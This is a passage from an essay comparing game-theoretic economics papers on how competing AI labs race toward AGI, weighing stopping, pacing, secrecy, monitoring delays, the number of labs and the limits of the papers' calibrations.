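Mistrust makes the problem worse. Suppose each firm might be the type that never stops, whatever the danger, and that detection takes two years on average. The paper's formulas then imply that if a firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop below about 9%, the only equilibrium is to race until disaster. Between 9% and 17%, stopping immediately and racing for ever are both possible equilibria. At 50%, the chance that two firms willing to stop race for ever is at most about 4%.

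In this example, stopping together is worth so much more than racing that endless racing becomes unavoidable only if a firm is very suspicious of the other. But if either firm really is the kind that never stops, disaster is certain, however much the firms trust each other.

Faster monitoring can make a stop less likely when trust is low. A firm that can quickly see whether its rival has stopped may wait for confirmation before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. With trust at about 8%, an immediate stop is possible when detection takes three years, impossible when it takes one year, and possible again when it takes less than about seven months. Clark concludes in *Import AI 468* that labs would need to share information about their progress and have tools to verify it, much as nuclear powers did for arms control.

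### Slowing down without stopping

Stopping for good is an extreme commitment, and in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) firms can instead change speed whenever they like. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, and disaster is possible only when the leading firm's technology is ahead of that knowledge. Firms can therefore "pace", meaning they advance no faster than safety knowledge does.

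Suppose that a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers that profit at 45% a year, the discount rate is 10%, and safety improves half as fast as a racing firm's technology. The paper's formulas give three ranges for the hazard that firms face once their technology gets ahead of safety.

| Hazard | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% a year | Racing only |
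| 2.5–25% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above 25% a year | Pacing, but not constant racing |

In the middle range, both firms prefer pacing, but they may still race if each expects the other to. Each firm's threat to race from then on if the other speeds up can hold the agreement together.

The threat is weaker if firms can hide their best models. A firm that races in secret builds a lead before its rival can respond, and keeps it afterwards. In the example with a hazard of 5% a year, pacing can last only if new models become public within about 16 months. At 3%, the limit is less than four months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release.

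### More firms and fewer precautions

Unlike these two papers, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) lets firms decide how much to spend on safety. Each firm in the model divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

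In *Existential Risk and the AGI Race*, Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita (2026) find that adding rivals speeds up the industry on balance. More rivals weaken each firm's incentive to race, because each firm has fewer resources and less influence over who wins. But they also weaken its incentive to be careful, because a firm's own carelessness matters only if that firm wins, and with more rivals it wins less often.

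When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though building AGI has a negative expected value. A disaster would hurt every firm no matter which one caused it, so each may as well take part and hope to win. Tan's two countries rushed for the same reason.

UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, suggests that this helps explain why some AI leaders warn about the technology while investing heavily in it. That is plausible, but a company might also do both because it believes that the danger is small enough to justify the rewards, or that its own AI will be safer than its rivals'.

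Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on safety depends on the number of firms. It can make the race safer when there are few firms, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but it makes the race more dangerous past the critical number. A limit on computing power could therefore make the race less safe in an industry with only a few labs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers or a cautious public project can sometimes help.

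### How the number of labs and restraint affect each model

| | Gan | Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a lab chooses | How much computing power to spend on research | When to stop for good | How to divide resources between speed and safety |
| Effect of more labs | Usually a faster and more dangerous race | A higher ceiling | A faster and more dangerous race |
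| Response to one lab's restraint | Rivals may slow down or speed up | At the ceiling, a rival that notices also stops | Rivals slow down if the commitment is credible |

In Gan's calibration, two labs take 28 months with a 53% risk, three take 18 months with a 75% risk, and four take 15 months with an 81% risk. This assumes that adding labs raises the total hazard only if the labs also speed up. If each lab instead adds its own hazard, each may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

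Fudenberg and Koh analyse two firms but note that the reasoning behind their ceiling also applies to more. With n level firms, each can take customers from a fraction (n − 1)/n of the market, so γ/2 in the formula becomes γ(n − 1)/n. At γ = 1, the ceiling is 1.0 for a single firm, 3.5 for two, 3.9 for three and 4.3 for five. The first rival raises the ceiling much more than any later one. A merger between two of five labs would therefore lower the ceiling only slightly, though it might affect the race in other ways.

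The models differ more on restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are the most hopeful, because a firm that credibly commits to caution leads its rivals to slow down, and all of them can gain. Gan finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. In *Racing to Ruin*, one firm can end the race by stopping, but only when the technology is dangerous enough that its rival no longer wants to continue alone. In all three models, slowing down in secret would not influence rivals, so a lab that hopes to set an example has to make its restraint visible.

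### What the calibrations leave out

None of these papers estimates its main numbers from observed races. Fudenberg and Koh chose their numbers to illustrate the mathematics, and the risks calculated from them are not forecasts. Gan's figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgement about a situation that has not happened yet, although they look more like forecasts because they are in months and percentages.

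Gan also fixes the amount of safety research. This simplification matters because serving customers earns nothing in the model. A lab free to choose would therefore move all the computing power it uses to serve customers into safety, which no real company could afford to do. A better test would let labs earn money from customers and choose how much to spend on safety.

Leaving out customers also makes the losses from delay look very small. Taking 69 months instead of 18 reduces the value of the labs' winnings by only about 12%, at a discount rate of 3% a year, while their chance of surviving to collect them rises from 25% to 94%. This helps explain why the best common rule is extremely slow. The best pace would be faster if the calculation included the revenue and medical advances that delay would postpone, and slower if it included the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone outside the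 labs.

Foreign competition is probably the most important omission for policy. Gan's common rule applies only to domestic labs and adds 51 months to the takeoff, whereas Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average. A rule that delayed American labs by seven months would use up that lead and, judging by Gan's other cases, leave the risk at roughly 60%.
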